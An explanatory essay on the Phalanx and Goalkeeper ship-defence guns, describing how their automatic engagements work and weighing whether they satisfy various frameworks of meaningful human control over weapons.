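# Phalanx, Goalkeeper and human control: why automatic ship-defence guns usually pass the test

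## How the ship guns work and what a human control test asks

Phalanx and Goalkeeper are automatic guns that protect warships against missiles and aircraft at very short range. Each combines radar, a computer and a fast-firing rotary cannon, and each can find a target, classify it as a threat, shoot at it and check the result without a person deciding on each shot. Navies call these guns close-in weapon systems, and they are a ship's last defence against whatever gets past its other weapons. Phalanx is American, Goalkeeper is Dutch, and both date from around 1980.

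The guns matter outside naval warfare because governments and campaigners have argued since 2013 about how much control people must keep over weapons that select their own targets. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, found that systems of this kind mostly escape objection in that debate. The guns may deserve this because of what they shoot at and where, or people may accept them because navies have used them for more than forty years. To tell which, we need to know what the guns do and what a test of human control checks.

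### Why navies wanted an automatic gun

On 21 October 1967, two Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Until then, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps, fleets had planned their air defence against piloted aircraft. Small, fast, low-flying missiles were a different threat, and even a small country could now use them. Later missiles were harder to defend against because they flew a few metres above the waves, where a ship's radar cannot detect them until they cross the horizon.

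Western navies first tried jamming and short-range defensive missiles. *Phalanx* (2021), from the naval history blog Naval Gazing, recounts that the early missiles were rather crude and that the US Navy also ordered a gun as a last resort. The Navy wanted it quickly, so the designers used an existing gun, the six-barrelled 20 mm Vulcan. General Dynamics, the maker of Phalanx, had a prototype aboard USS King in 1973. In another trial, the Navy fired several kinds of missile at a retired destroyer carrying the gun, which shot them all down. The 1977 trials aboard USS Bigelow added heavy jamming, and the radar had to pick out small targets against nearby islands.

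Production of Phalanx began in 1978, with first orders for 23 American and 14 foreign systems, and USS Coral Sea received the first production guns in 1980. By 2017, according to Bode and Watts, the makers had built more than 850 for over twenty states. The US Army put the same gun on trailers in 2005 to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells, a use known as C-RAM (counter rocket, artillery and mortar). At sea, there have been few occasions to use the gun for its intended purpose. One was on 30 January 2024, when USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

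The Dutch firm Hollandse Signaalapparaten, now Thales Nederland, started work on Goalkeeper in 1975 and showed a prototype to the Royal Netherlands Navy in 1979.

### One engagement, step by step

A Phalanx engagement begins when the crew loads the magazine, switches the gun on and selects automatic mode, before any missile appears. From then on, a search radar inside the white dome turns 90 times a minute. According to NavWeaps, the first production model's radar picks up an incoming object at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), and the computer begins to track it.

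The program then evaluates the threat by comparing the track with stored criteria, chiefly whether the object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit. It treats any object that meets the criteria as a target, so an object that moves like a missile can count as a target even if it isn't one. Phalanx ignores the coded radio replies by which friendly aircraft identify themselves (identification friend or foe, or IFF). It can process up to six threats at a time and ranks them by priority.

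The mount then swings towards the highest-ranked threat, and a second radar, the tracking radar, takes over. It covers a much smaller piece of sky but measures far more precisely. NavWeaps puts the hand-over at 5 miles, and other published descriptions put it at about 4.5 nautical miles. The tracking radar follows the target, and the gun opens fire when the computer predicts a good chance of a hit.

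Accounts differ more about the range at which this happens. NavWeaps gives about 2 miles, while others give about 1 nautical mile. The shorter figure seems more likely for the older ammunition, because NavWeaps lists its maximum effective range as 1,625 yards, a little under 1,500 metres. Ignoring air resistance, a round fired at 1,113 metres a second at a missile one nautical mile away and closing at 300 metres a second would meet it just under 1,500 metres from the ship. A round fired when the missile was two miles away would meet it well beyond the round's effective range. Longer barrels and better ammunition have since extended the gun's reach, so both figures are only rough guides to the guns now at sea.

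The current Phalanx gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and has a magazine of 1,550 rounds, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021). A full magazine therefore lasts about twenty seconds. The rounds are solid metal penetrators with no explosive, so to destroy a missile they must either set off its warhead or damage its body enough for the airflow to tear it apart.

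While the gun fires, the tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it. According to NavWeaps, the third round is usually on target. If so, that accuracy comes from the initial aim rather than the correction, because dozens of rounds are already in the air before the first one reaches the missile. The adjustments happen too fast for a person to make or approve.

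The last step is kill assessment. The computer treats the target as destroyed when it vanishes from the radar, or when its speed and course change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops firing. An older Navy fact file, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists the whole chain from search to cease-fire and notes that separate systems usually perform these functions. In automatic mode, no sailor has to perform any of these functions.

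This self-sufficiency was deliberate. According to NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the US Navy's ships, the Navy fielded Phalanx as a stand-alone defence before its ship-wide combat system, Aegis, was fully operational. A gun with its own radar and computer keeps working when the rest of the ship is damaged. But when it works alone, it evaluates a contact without information the crew may have from other sources, such as that a friendly helicopter is due back. On ships that have Aegis, Phalanx can take data from it, which provides some of this missing information but not all of it.

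Goalkeeper follows much the same sequence with a bigger gun. Its seven-barrelled 30 mm cannon, the type carried by the American A-10 attack aircraft, fires 4,200 heavier rounds a minute. The extra weight helps against a supersonic missile, which can still hit the ship after taking damage. Goalkeeper's search radar handles up to 18 targets at once, and the system can use IFF replies to rule out friendly aircraft. Like Phalanx, Goalkeeper selects its next target automatically. Descriptions of it often stress this feature, but the difference in IFF matters more for human control.

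The Netherlands still uses Goalkeeper on frigates, landing ships and a support ship, and completed sea trials of a modernised version in 2018. The other listed users are Belgium, Chile, Peru, Portugal, Qatar and South Korea. Britain fitted it to several classes of ship but has since stopped using it, in some cases replacing it with Phalanx.

### Automatic and manual mode

The most useful public description of the modes is the chapter *Close-In Weapon System Radar* in the U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000). In automatic mode, the computer program determines which contact is a threat and engages it through to the kill. In manual mode, the system does the same up to the shot, then shows the operator a "recommend fire" indication, and the gun fires only if the operator orders it.

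"Manual" is therefore slightly misleading. Nobody aims the gun by hand or has to search the sky for the target. The operator receives a finished recommendation, and manual mode stops the process until the operator accepts it.

Sailors control Phalanx from two panels. One is near the gun and is used mainly for checks. The other is in the Combat Information Center, where the crew assembles the radar picture and directs the ship's weapons. An operator at a panel sets the mode on orders from the ship's command. The crew can also leave the gun off or in standby, and can adjust the upper and lower speed limits within the range the system allows. The builders set other limits, including the stops that keep the gun from firing into its own ship. The operator can break off an engagement with a manual override.

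On some ships without Aegis, the same choice also exists in the Ship Self-Defense System, which links the ship's radars, guns, missiles and decoys. This system can recommend that its operators engage a target or, in its own automatic mode, fire the weapons itself. To know whether a person approved a given burst, one would then have to know the settings of both that system and the gun.

The British government has blurred the distinction between the modes. Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the Ministry of Defence in November 2014, named Phalanx as an exception to the rule that humans acquire all targets, but added that a human must still authorise the release of weapons (quoted in full by Bode and Watts). His answer is plainly right for manual mode, but it is right for automatic mode only if switching the mode on counts as authorising every shot that follows. Most of the dispute is about whether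 it should.

### What a test of human control asks

The non-governmental organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It soon became a focus of the talks on autonomous weapons that states have held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. The idea is that people must understand and influence a use of force enough to be answerable for it. People still disagree about how much is enough, and Article 36 proposed the term partly to open that discussion.

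Two limits are fairly clear. A machine that applies force with no human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. An operator who runs one of the guns in manual mode but approves every recommendation by reflex would not be exercising control either.

A good deal of the rest of the test depends on what the human is supposed to control. Article 36 has called for control "over individual attacks" (Roff and Moyes, 2021, *Meaningful Human Control*), while others have applied the term differently. A Phalanx might run in automatic mode for an hour and fire at three missiles. If the hour is one attack, the officer who switched the mode on controlled it. If each burst is an attack, nobody decided on any of the three, although somebody may have been able to stop them. Roff and Moyes also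 ask how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, given that control over existing weapons is already limited.

A test of human control needs criteria that an outsider can check: what the weapon may fire at, where, for how long, and under what supervision. The best-known set comes from SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, which wrote it with the International Committee of the Red Cross. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) instead propose "if-then" rules that match the level of control to the circumstances. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it performs its tasks, and the "then" part sets how much of the work a human must do. A defender of the ship guns needs rules that allow a low level of human control in some cases, and these do so where the circumstances are narrow enough.

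### Where the two modes fall on Sharkey's scale

Amoroso and Tamburrini take their levels, with small changes, from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey 2016) adapted the scale from research on how people supervise machines. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018), written for the treaty talks, judged each level.

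In this debate, a person is usually said to be "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire without that person's decision, "on the loop" if the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if neither holds. Bode and Watts match these labels to Sharkey's levels, but they put the boundary between "in" and "on" in a different place. The last column of the table labels each gun mode by what the operator does.

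| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict | Label in Bode and Watts | Gun mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | In the loop | Neither |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | In the loop | Neither |
| 3 | Must approve a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable | On the loop | Manual |
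| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable | On the loop | Automatic, if the crew has time to stop it |
| 5 | Takes no part | Unacceptable | Out of the loop | Automatic, if the crew does not |

Manual mode belongs at level 3 because the program selects the target and a human must approve the attack. This operator is in the loop in the usual sense, and Bode and Watts describe manual mode that way when they explain how air defence systems work. Yet their table labels approval before attack "on the loop". The inconsistency reflects a real doubt about whether approving a machine's choice amounts to making a choice. Bode and Watts argue that when the system runs at machine speed, approval becomes in practice a veto that the operator has little time to use, so level 3 becomes level 4.

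The same reasoning applies one step down. Automatic mode is nominally level 4: a supervisor watches and can override. If the seconds available are too few for anyone to notice an error and act on it, the veto exists only on paper and the gun operates at level 5. Its place on the scale thus depends on a measurement, and reading the manual will not settle it. (Current Phalanx guns also have a thermal camera, through which an operator can pick out a boat or a slow aircraft by eye. That comes closer to level 1, but it is a different job from stopping missiles.)

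Taken at face value, Sharkey's guideline fails both modes. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the guns pass every serious test. His objection to level 3 is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. At level 4 he adds that time pressure leaves no room for doubt. As necessary conditions for meaningful control he asks that a commander or operator:

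- have full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack;
- be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned;
- take an active mental part in the attack;
- have time to deliberate on the target and on the likely harm to others;
- have a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

The override on Phalanx partly meets the last condition, and a crew with a good radar picture may come close to meeting the first. The guns most clearly fail the condition of time to deliberate, because they are designed to act without it.

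How much this counts against them is less obvious. Sharkey's examples involve people, such as men loading rakes onto a truck whom an observer mistakes for gunmen, or a man firing a rifle who turns out to be shooting a wolf among his goats. In such cases deliberation can change the decision. When a missile is heading for the ship, there is hardly anything to deliberate about except whether it really is a missile and what lies behind it in the line of fire. The scale accurately measures how little the human does, but not how much there was to decide. Criteria like SIPRI's are meant to take that into account.

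### The activation window and the engagement window

Defenders and critics of the guns both base arguments on time, but they often mean different periods. The activation window is the whole period when automatic mode is on. The engagement window is the few seconds between detecting a single target and the last moment when firing at it is useful.

Suppose a frigate passes through a strait where its captain expects an attack, and the crew keeps Phalanx in automatic mode for two hours. Those two hours are the activation window. If a missile appears during that time, the engagement window is a tiny fraction of it. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* puts the time from first detecting an anti-ship missile to engaging it at less than a minute for a ship's defences as a whole. A short-range gun can have far less time, depending on the missile's speed.

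Shortening the activation window increases human control, but shortening the engagement window reduces it. With an activation window of ten minutes instead of two hours, the officer who orders automatic mode can know fairly well which aircraft and ships are nearby, and little can change before the mode goes off again. With an engagement window of five seconds instead of fifty, the supervisor loses most of the chance to spot a mistake. A criterion that limits "duration" must therefore specify which window it limits.

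The two windows also differ in who controls them. The ship's command sets the activation window by deciding when automatic mode goes on and off. The engagement window depends mostly on the attacker, whose missile may fly faster or lower, and on how early the ship's radar detects it. A navy can therefore promise a short activation window but not a long engagement window.

The two are also linked in practice. If a missile leaves only seconds to respond, the crew may not have time to switch the gun on after detecting it, so they have to do so in advance. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Its Phalanx was in standby and did not fire. A captain who concludes from this that the gun should already be on will leave automatic mode on for longer, which lengthens the only window the ship's command can keep short.

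## The case that tight limits make the guns acceptable

A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic mode no longer decides on each shot. But people have already decided most of what the gun can hit and where, and an operator can still stop it. Defenders of the guns regard this as control exercised mostly in advance.

Their argument is at its strongest in this form:

1. A person controls a use of force if they can foresee its effects well enough to answer for them and can keep those effects within limits.
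2. How well a person can foresee a weapon's effects depends at least as much on how narrow its task is as on who approves each shot.
3. The ship guns have a very narrow task. In automatic mode they fire at fast objects heading for the ship, at a range of a mile or two, while a crew watches.
4. So an officer who knows the gun and its surroundings controls what it does by ordering automatic mode.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which seems right. An officer who switches on a gun after working out everything it could plausibly hit has a better claim to be in control than a sailor who approves every shot of a weapon he barely understands, even though the sailor takes part more often. Premise 3 is harder to assess, because a weapon can have a narrow range of targets and still operate for a long time or in a crowded place.

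### The SIPRI and Red Cross framework

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, breaks this narrowness down into separate measures. It starts from the problem that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the person who activates it does not know which object it will hit, when, or exactly where. Phalanx shares this problem. To make up for it, users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and they must exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack. The measures for meeting these requirements fall into three groups.

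Controls on the weapon's parameters limit the type of target, the target profile, where and how long the weapon operates, and the effects of its ammunition. They also include fail-safe mechanisms, which shut the weapon down if it malfunctions or leaves its set boundaries. Designers build in some of these limits, and users set others.

Controls on the environment limit what else the weapon could hit. Users can choose a place without civilians, keep civilians out of it or warn them away. At sea, they can declare an exclusion zone and tell ships and aircraft about it by radio. On land, armies have put warning signs and fences around minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that these did not protect civilians effectively, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. A defender of the ship guns can fairly reply that these mines are aimed at people and have nobody watching them.

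Controls through human-machine interaction include training and the means to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off. One supervisor is probably too few. The study cites a formula from research on robot vehicles: the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. A ship gun counted as one vehicle with one payload needs three people. The formula fits a gun on a crewed ship only loosely, but the reason behind it still applies, since one person cannot watch the targets, the surroundings and the machine all at once. A warship has an advantage here because a team already works in its Combat Information Center.

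In June 2019 SIPRI and the Red Cross held a workshop in Stockholm, where participants tried out combinations of these controls on fictional uses of weapons on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited every case. Most cases needed all three groups, but strong controls in one group could make up for weak ones in another. One of the study's examples is a ship defending itself against a large number of incoming missiles. People cannot supervise well at that speed, so Boulanin and colleagues call for stricter controls on the weapon and its environment. For some anti-materiel weapons they go further and accept that supervision might be unnecessary, provided the other controls make it sufficiently certain that no protected person or object is at risk. (Some critics of the guns deny that anything can outweigh weak supervision.)

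This trading has a limit, because human involvement at earlier stages, such as design, cannot replace control at the point of use. The user has to judge the specific attack, so it is not enough for the captain to trust that engineers and lawyers settled the matter around 1980. The captain's order to switch the gun to automatic mode can still provide this control, because the study counts activation as the start of the use phase, and the captain can judge the circumstances at that time and place.

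### Phalanx in automatic mode, measure by measure

The table applies the framework to Phalanx in automatic mode at sea. The scores are an interpretation of public descriptions of the gun, not a finding by SIPRI or the Red Cross. "Depends on use" marks measures that the gun's design leaves to the ship's command.

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapon's parameters** | | |
| Type of target | Met | The program looks for fast objects that threaten the ship, and has no profile for people. |
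| Target profile | Partly met | Speed and course rule out most traffic, but a friendly aircraft that matches is a target too. |
| Area | Met | The gun stays with the ship and is effective only at very short range. |
| Duration | Depends on use | The crew can switch automatic mode off at any time, but may also leave it on for hours. |
| Effects | Partly met | The rounds do not explode and a full magazine lasts about twenty seconds, but rounds that miss fly on. |
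| Fail-safe mechanisms | Partly met | Stops keep the gun from firing into its own ship. The crew must catch a wrong target. |
| **The environment** | | |
| Understanding of the surroundings | Depends on use | The crew may have a good radar picture, but the gun uses only part of it. |
| Keeping protected people and objects away | Depends on use | This is easy in empty ocean and hard in a busy strait. |
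| Exclusion zones and warnings | Depends on use | A ship can warn others by radio but cannot fence off the sea. |
| **Human-machine interaction** | | |
| Supervision | Met | An operator in the Combat Information Center can watch the gun. |
| Ability to intervene | Weak | The override works, but the operator may have only seconds to use it. |
| Training | Partly met | Navies train their operators, but outsiders can hardly check how well operators know the gun's errors. |

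Training gets a middling score because the standard is high. Operators should know how the weapon works and when to distrust it, and they should have practised handling rare situations its designers did not plan for. Skills also fade without practice, and a crew may go years without facing a real missile.

The gun does best on the measures its designers could build in and worst on the ability to intervene. Its results on every measure of the environment depend on the captain. If strict limits must make up for weak supervision, the captain has to meet the conditions in the rows marked "depends on use". The case for automatic mode is good when the crew expects an attack in open ocean, has a clear radar picture and has no friendly aircraft in the air. It is much weaker in a crowded strait with helicopters nearby.

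So the framework can be used to judge a particular use of Phalanx, but not to approve the gun in general. The claim that the guns usually pass holds only if navies usually switch them on in the right conditions.

### Why a campaign against autonomous weapons accepts Phalanx

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty that prohibits weapons operating without meaningful human control. Phalanx picks its own targets, but Docherty (2020), in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a set of questions and answers written for the campaign, judges that Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's system for intercepting rockets, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". She adds that the final treaty would be unlikely to restrict their use.

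She gives four reasons: the systems operate within tight parameters, their environments are relatively controlled, they target munitions and not people, and a human has an opportunity to override them. These closely match the SIPRI and Red Cross groups, and two of the four fall under the weapon's parameters.

This endorsement carries some weight because it comes from a campaign for a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons. The proposed treaty would cover every weapon, including existing ones, that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor inputs, but it would restrict only those that raise serious problems. Phalanx falls within the treaty's scope but would not be restricted.

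Still, the judgement takes up a few sentences and begins with "seem". It is also in some tension with Docherty's own account of control, which combines three kinds of component:

- Decision-making components include an understanding of the surroundings and enough time to deliberate.
- Technological components include reliability and the ability to step in after activation.
- Operational components are limits on where and when a weapon operates and what it may target.

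The ship guns do well on the operational components and tolerably on the technological ones. They fail on time to deliberate, as they did on Sharkey's list of conditions. Docherty says that a combination of components determines whether control is meaningful, so the guns could still pass, but she does not say how far strength in one component can make up for weakness in another.

Of her four reasons, the claim that the guns operate in "relatively controlled environments" needs the most support. A navy can guarantee that the gun's program has no profile for people, but not that anyone controls the sea around the ship. Because the ship carries the gun everywhere it goes, the waters around it will be controlled only on some days.

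### Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, base their "if-then" rules on three requirements. A human must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not end in an attack on civilians. It must also be possible to hold a human criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the law. Decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property must come from a moral agent, which a machine is not.

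Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that a uniform rule on human control can sensibly cover every weapon. A rule strict enough for a weapon that searches for targets among civilians would also ban Phalanx, even though, they write, its lawfulness in war had not been disputed. They propose that, by default, a human must choose the target, as at the top two levels of Sharkey's scale. A weapon could operate with less human control only if states had agreed internationally on an exception for that weapon and that use.

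Amoroso and Tamburrini in effect make an exception for defence against munitions, although its wording has changed. In the 2019 version, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they suggest that supervision with a veto might be enough for systems that defend human-occupied sites or vehicles, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German system MANTIS. The 2021 version reserves this level of control for weapons with exclusively anti-materiel defensive functions. Incoming missiles and shells qualify as targets because they are military objects with nobody inside.

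Under the 2019 wording, Phalanx qualifies whatever it shoots at, because there are sailors on the ship it defends. The 2021 wording makes the answer depend on the target, and navies also bought Phalanx to defend against aircraft. If a weapon may engage targets with people inside, Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to approve each one, even on the high seas with no civilians present, which for Phalanx means manual mode. Taken strictly, the 2021 wording therefore accepts automatic mode against missiles but not against crewed aircraft. However, Phalanx sorts objects by speed and course and cannot tell whether anyone is aboard.

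The exception also takes effect only when states agree on it, and in 2021 the treaty that would contain it was hypothetical. Until states agree, the strict default applies and automatic mode fails the test. A 2021 Red Cross proposal would avoid this problem. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, the proposal prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and permits the rest under constraints that include supervision and a veto. They prefer a stricter default because states could otherwise field new weapons that no prohibition had foreseen. That is a good reason to be wary of new weapons, but it gives little reason to think that a captain who uses Phalanx today lacks control.

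If the veto is meaningless in practice, automatic mode counts as full autonomy within preset limits, or "boxed autonomy", which Amoroso and Tamburrini generally reject. They leave open one possible exception, where the limits on space and time are so strict that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human operator.

Two of their examples show how little room there is for the weapon to choose its own target. If an operator identifies a particular line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, the operator has still chosen the targets. If the operator instead marks out a "kill box" and a British Brimstone missile searches it for a target, they think the missile has made the choice, although they call the case borderline. An earlier Brimstone that worked only in this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal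 Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

Phalanx falls somewhere between the two. It fires only at what comes towards the ship, which ties its targets more closely to a human purpose than searching a kill box does. But nobody has identified a target when the captain orders automatic mode, and there may not be one for hours, so Phalanx is arguably closer to the kill box. Anyone who defends the guns with this model therefore has to show that the supervisor can veto an engagement in practice.

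### Control before activation

Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which places meaningful human control earlier still, when commanders plan an attack. They find this too permissive. Planning works for targets that commanders already know about and can map, but it is of little use for targets that appear unexpectedly, and it leaves the weapon unrestrained once deployed.

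The planners of a Goalkeeper deployment can decide that the gun should fire at missiles and where the frigate sails, but they cannot decide about a particular missile that nobody has launched yet. The Dutch approach is right that many people share in controlling a weapon, but applying it to these guns requires a further argument that choosing a kind of target, rather than each individual target, is enough.

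In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen borrows the idea of bounded rationality from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people reason well only within narrow limits of knowledge and attention. Schraagen argues that machines, similarly, act autonomously only within a simplified model of the world that people have built for them. He distinguishes platform autonomy, a weapon's capacity to select and engage targets on its own, from mission autonomy, which concerns what the weapon should do and under which constraints. Humans decide the mission, which sets the bounds within which the platform acts.

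Phalanx and Goalkeeper fit this description well. Operators set limits on a target's speed and angle of approach. The guns work without help in the setting they were built for, but they don't set goals or learn. Schraagen also points out that "selecting a target" can mean either the gun's selection of a particular object after activation or people's earlier selection of the parameters that made that object a target. He thinks that looking only at what happens after activation is like blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the way the hospital was organised.

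This account explains well where control over the guns comes from, but it is less useful for deciding whether there is enough control, because almost any weapon would pass. Schraagen applies the same reasoning to loitering munitions, which can search a wide area for hours before they attack, and concludes that these too are under human control because people programmed their parameters. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, whose definition he criticises, distinguish weapons for which a person chooses a specific target from weapons for which a person chooses only a class of targets over a broad area. Schraagen plays down this distinction. The ship guns also select targets within a class, though over a small area. Since every programmed weapon has bounds of some kind, the case for the guns depends on how tight theirs are.

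Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, makes a more practical proposal for how someone can be responsible for machines that act faster than people can think, such as an automatic weapon firing at incoming missiles. Before an operation, a commander would draw up an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide.

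The work lies in the preparation. Together with lawyers, engineers and other experts, the commander would run the system through simulated scenarios, slowed down so that a person can follow each decision. The directive would then record, among other things:

- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable;
- the conditions and missions for which the commander authorises it;
- who is responsible for which of its functions;
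- what data it must keep for review afterwards.

A directive for Phalanx might also name the speed limits, the friendly flights the crew must check before switching to automatic mode, and the events after which the crew must switch it off, so the commander would have deliberated before the engagement.

Devitt acknowledges a weakness in the medical parallel. There is plenty of evidence that care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody planned for. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, has a limited set of functions and cannot change its mind. This reply helps a good deal for a gun with as few functions as Phalanx, but it does not fully answer the worry, because circumstances can change unexpectedly at sea too.

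Another difference, which may matter more, is that patients sign directives about their own bodies, while a commander signs one whose mistakes could harm the pilot of a friendly helicopter, who has signed nothing. Devitt notes that commanders would still risk legal responsibility and lasting guilt. That gives them a reason to take care, but it does not replace the pilot's consent. She argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, the weapon should have a directive that explains why and lets others scrutinise the reasons, but she does not claim that the directive itself justifies the weapon.

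### Does choosing a mode count as choosing a target?

Someone could accept all these limits and still object that authorising a mode is not the same as choosing a target. Docherty seems to share this worry, since she writes that just switching on a weapon is not enough for meaningful control.

On this view, a separate decision about each missile would add little, because a missile, unlike a soldier, cannot stop being a lawful target by surrendering or being wounded. Even under a very strict ethical view that requires a human to reason about every use of force, Boulanin and colleagues suggest a possible exception for purely military targets with nobody inside, such as missiles.

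This does not fully answer the objection. Suppose a doctor leaves a standing order that any patient in anaphylactic shock should get adrenaline. She has done more than flip a switch, because she has decided how to treat patients she has not met. But a nurse still has to recognise that a patient is in anaphylactic shock. When Phalanx is in automatic mode, the program classifies an object as a missile, and no human makes that decision at the time.

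Whether the officer's order covers that decision depends on how far the officer could rely on the program in the circumstances. Under a test proposed by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, a commander controls an outcome if the commander can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not follow without that order. Here the desired outcome is that the gun fires only at missiles that threaten the ship. On a clear night in open ocean, with every friendly aircraft accounted for, the order to switch to automatic mode comes close to meeting the test. If a helicopter returns early on an unexpected course, the situation no longer resembles the one the officer had in mind, and the officer may not have controlled what the gun does next. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that commanders can claim such control only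 if they have good grounds for thinking that the real situation matches their picture of it.

Two officers can therefore give the same order but have different degrees of control. One has checked the radar picture, knows which flights are due and has set the gun's speed limits accordingly. That officer has made a decision about every missile that arrives while the radar picture remains accurate. The other switches on automatic mode because that is routine in these waters, and Docherty's remark about the switch is a fair criticism of that officer.

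The longer a gun stays in automatic mode, the less likely it is that what the officer knew about the surroundings still holds, which is why Boulanin and colleagues want strict limits on duration. The information behind an order given at midnight may be badly out of date by two o'clock, even if the gun has worked correctly. A navy that relies on this argument should probably treat the order as temporary and have an officer check the surroundings and renew it, or else switch automatic mode off.

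## The case that accepted weapons set the standard

If a proposed definition of meaningful human control would forbid Phalanx in automatic mode, one could conclude that more than twenty navies have been using force irresponsibly for decades, or that something is wrong with the definition. Those who blame the definition can argue that we are surer the guns are acceptable than we are of any definition. Hardly anyone thinks a frigate's crew acts wrongly when it lets a gun shoot down a missile a few seconds away, whereas states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on what control means. On this view, a sensible rule has to allow the guns.

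The argument from tight limits fails if the limits turn out to be loose. The argument from accepted use doesn't depend on them in the same way, because it treats decades of open use with little protest as support in itself. But that record might show that the guns are safe, that they are lawful, or only that states will refuse to sign a treaty against them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the last could be true even if the guns were neither safe nor lawful.

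### Crootof's argument from weapons already in use

Early campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons mostly wrote about future weapons. Human Rights Watch (2012) said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and classed automatic defences against incoming munitions as "precursors". The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, replied that such weapons already existed and that both sides of the debate had overlooked them because their definitions were poor.

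Her own definition covers any weapon system that can select and engage targets independently, using information it gathers and limits people have programmed. A landmine that explodes under pressure only reacts to a trigger, so she calls it automated. Phalanx compares an object's speed and course with stored criteria before it fires, so she classes it as autonomous, along with Goalkeeper, the Russian AK-630 and the Italian DARDO.

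This definition classifies a weapon by what it can do, whatever mode the crew selects. Crootof compares the weapon to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can either clean a dirty spot the owner picks or work its way around the whole room. The Roomba is still an autonomous robot if its owner only ever uses the first mode. Likewise, a Phalanx that a navy runs only in manual mode is still an autonomous weapon, and whether anyone supervises it is a matter for regulation.

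Writers with quite different aims have classified Phalanx in much the same way. Canellas and Haga use it to show that autonomous weapons "are already here", and Müller's *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* includes it among the systems under discussion. The Heritage Foundation's *A Manual Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict* lists it among current weapons that may meet the American definition of "autonomous".

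Calling the guns automatic seems a shaky basis for exempting them. Human Rights Watch did so using Noel Sharkey's distinction, under which a robot is automatic if it works in a structured environment and autonomous if it works in an open one. Crootof asks what a structured environment in war would be. Her objection seems right, since the same gun would change category when its ship left the open ocean for a busy strait. Human Rights Watch's own definition also counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop, and Phalanx may well meet that description.

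Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that all support meaningful human control but define it differently. State X requires a human to approve every action, State Y requires only a veto, and State Z accepts the original programming as enough. In automatic mode, Phalanx would fail State X's test, pass State Z's, and pass State Y's if a human could actually use the veto.

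Crootof thinks this vagueness can be useful because it lets states agree on a principle first and work out the details later. But she wants any requirement of human control to add to the existing law on targeting and never weaken it. That law obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

The minimum standard therefore comes from existing law rather than existing weapons. An officer who leaves Phalanx in automatic mode in a crowded strait, without checking which aircraft are expected, could fail to meet it no matter how long navies have owned the gun. The 2016 article therefore supports the fixed-point argument less than a reader of the earlier article might expect.

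The 2015 article comes closer to that argument in a footnote on the conditions for control that Sharkey's committee proposed, which closely resemble Sharkey's own list. Crootof objects that requiring all of them for every target would forbid many weapons now in use. An opponent could accept that consequence, so the objection also needs some reason to think that the present use of these weapons is acceptable.

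### Long use as evidence of safety

A long record is evidence of safety only if the weapon had many chances to go wrong. Phalanx guns have together spent a very long time at sea, but they could not have shot at a friendly helicopter while in standby, and were unlikely to do so in automatic mode when the ocean around them was empty. Judging their safety would require knowing how often something other than a threat came near a gun in automatic mode, and navies do not normally publish that number.

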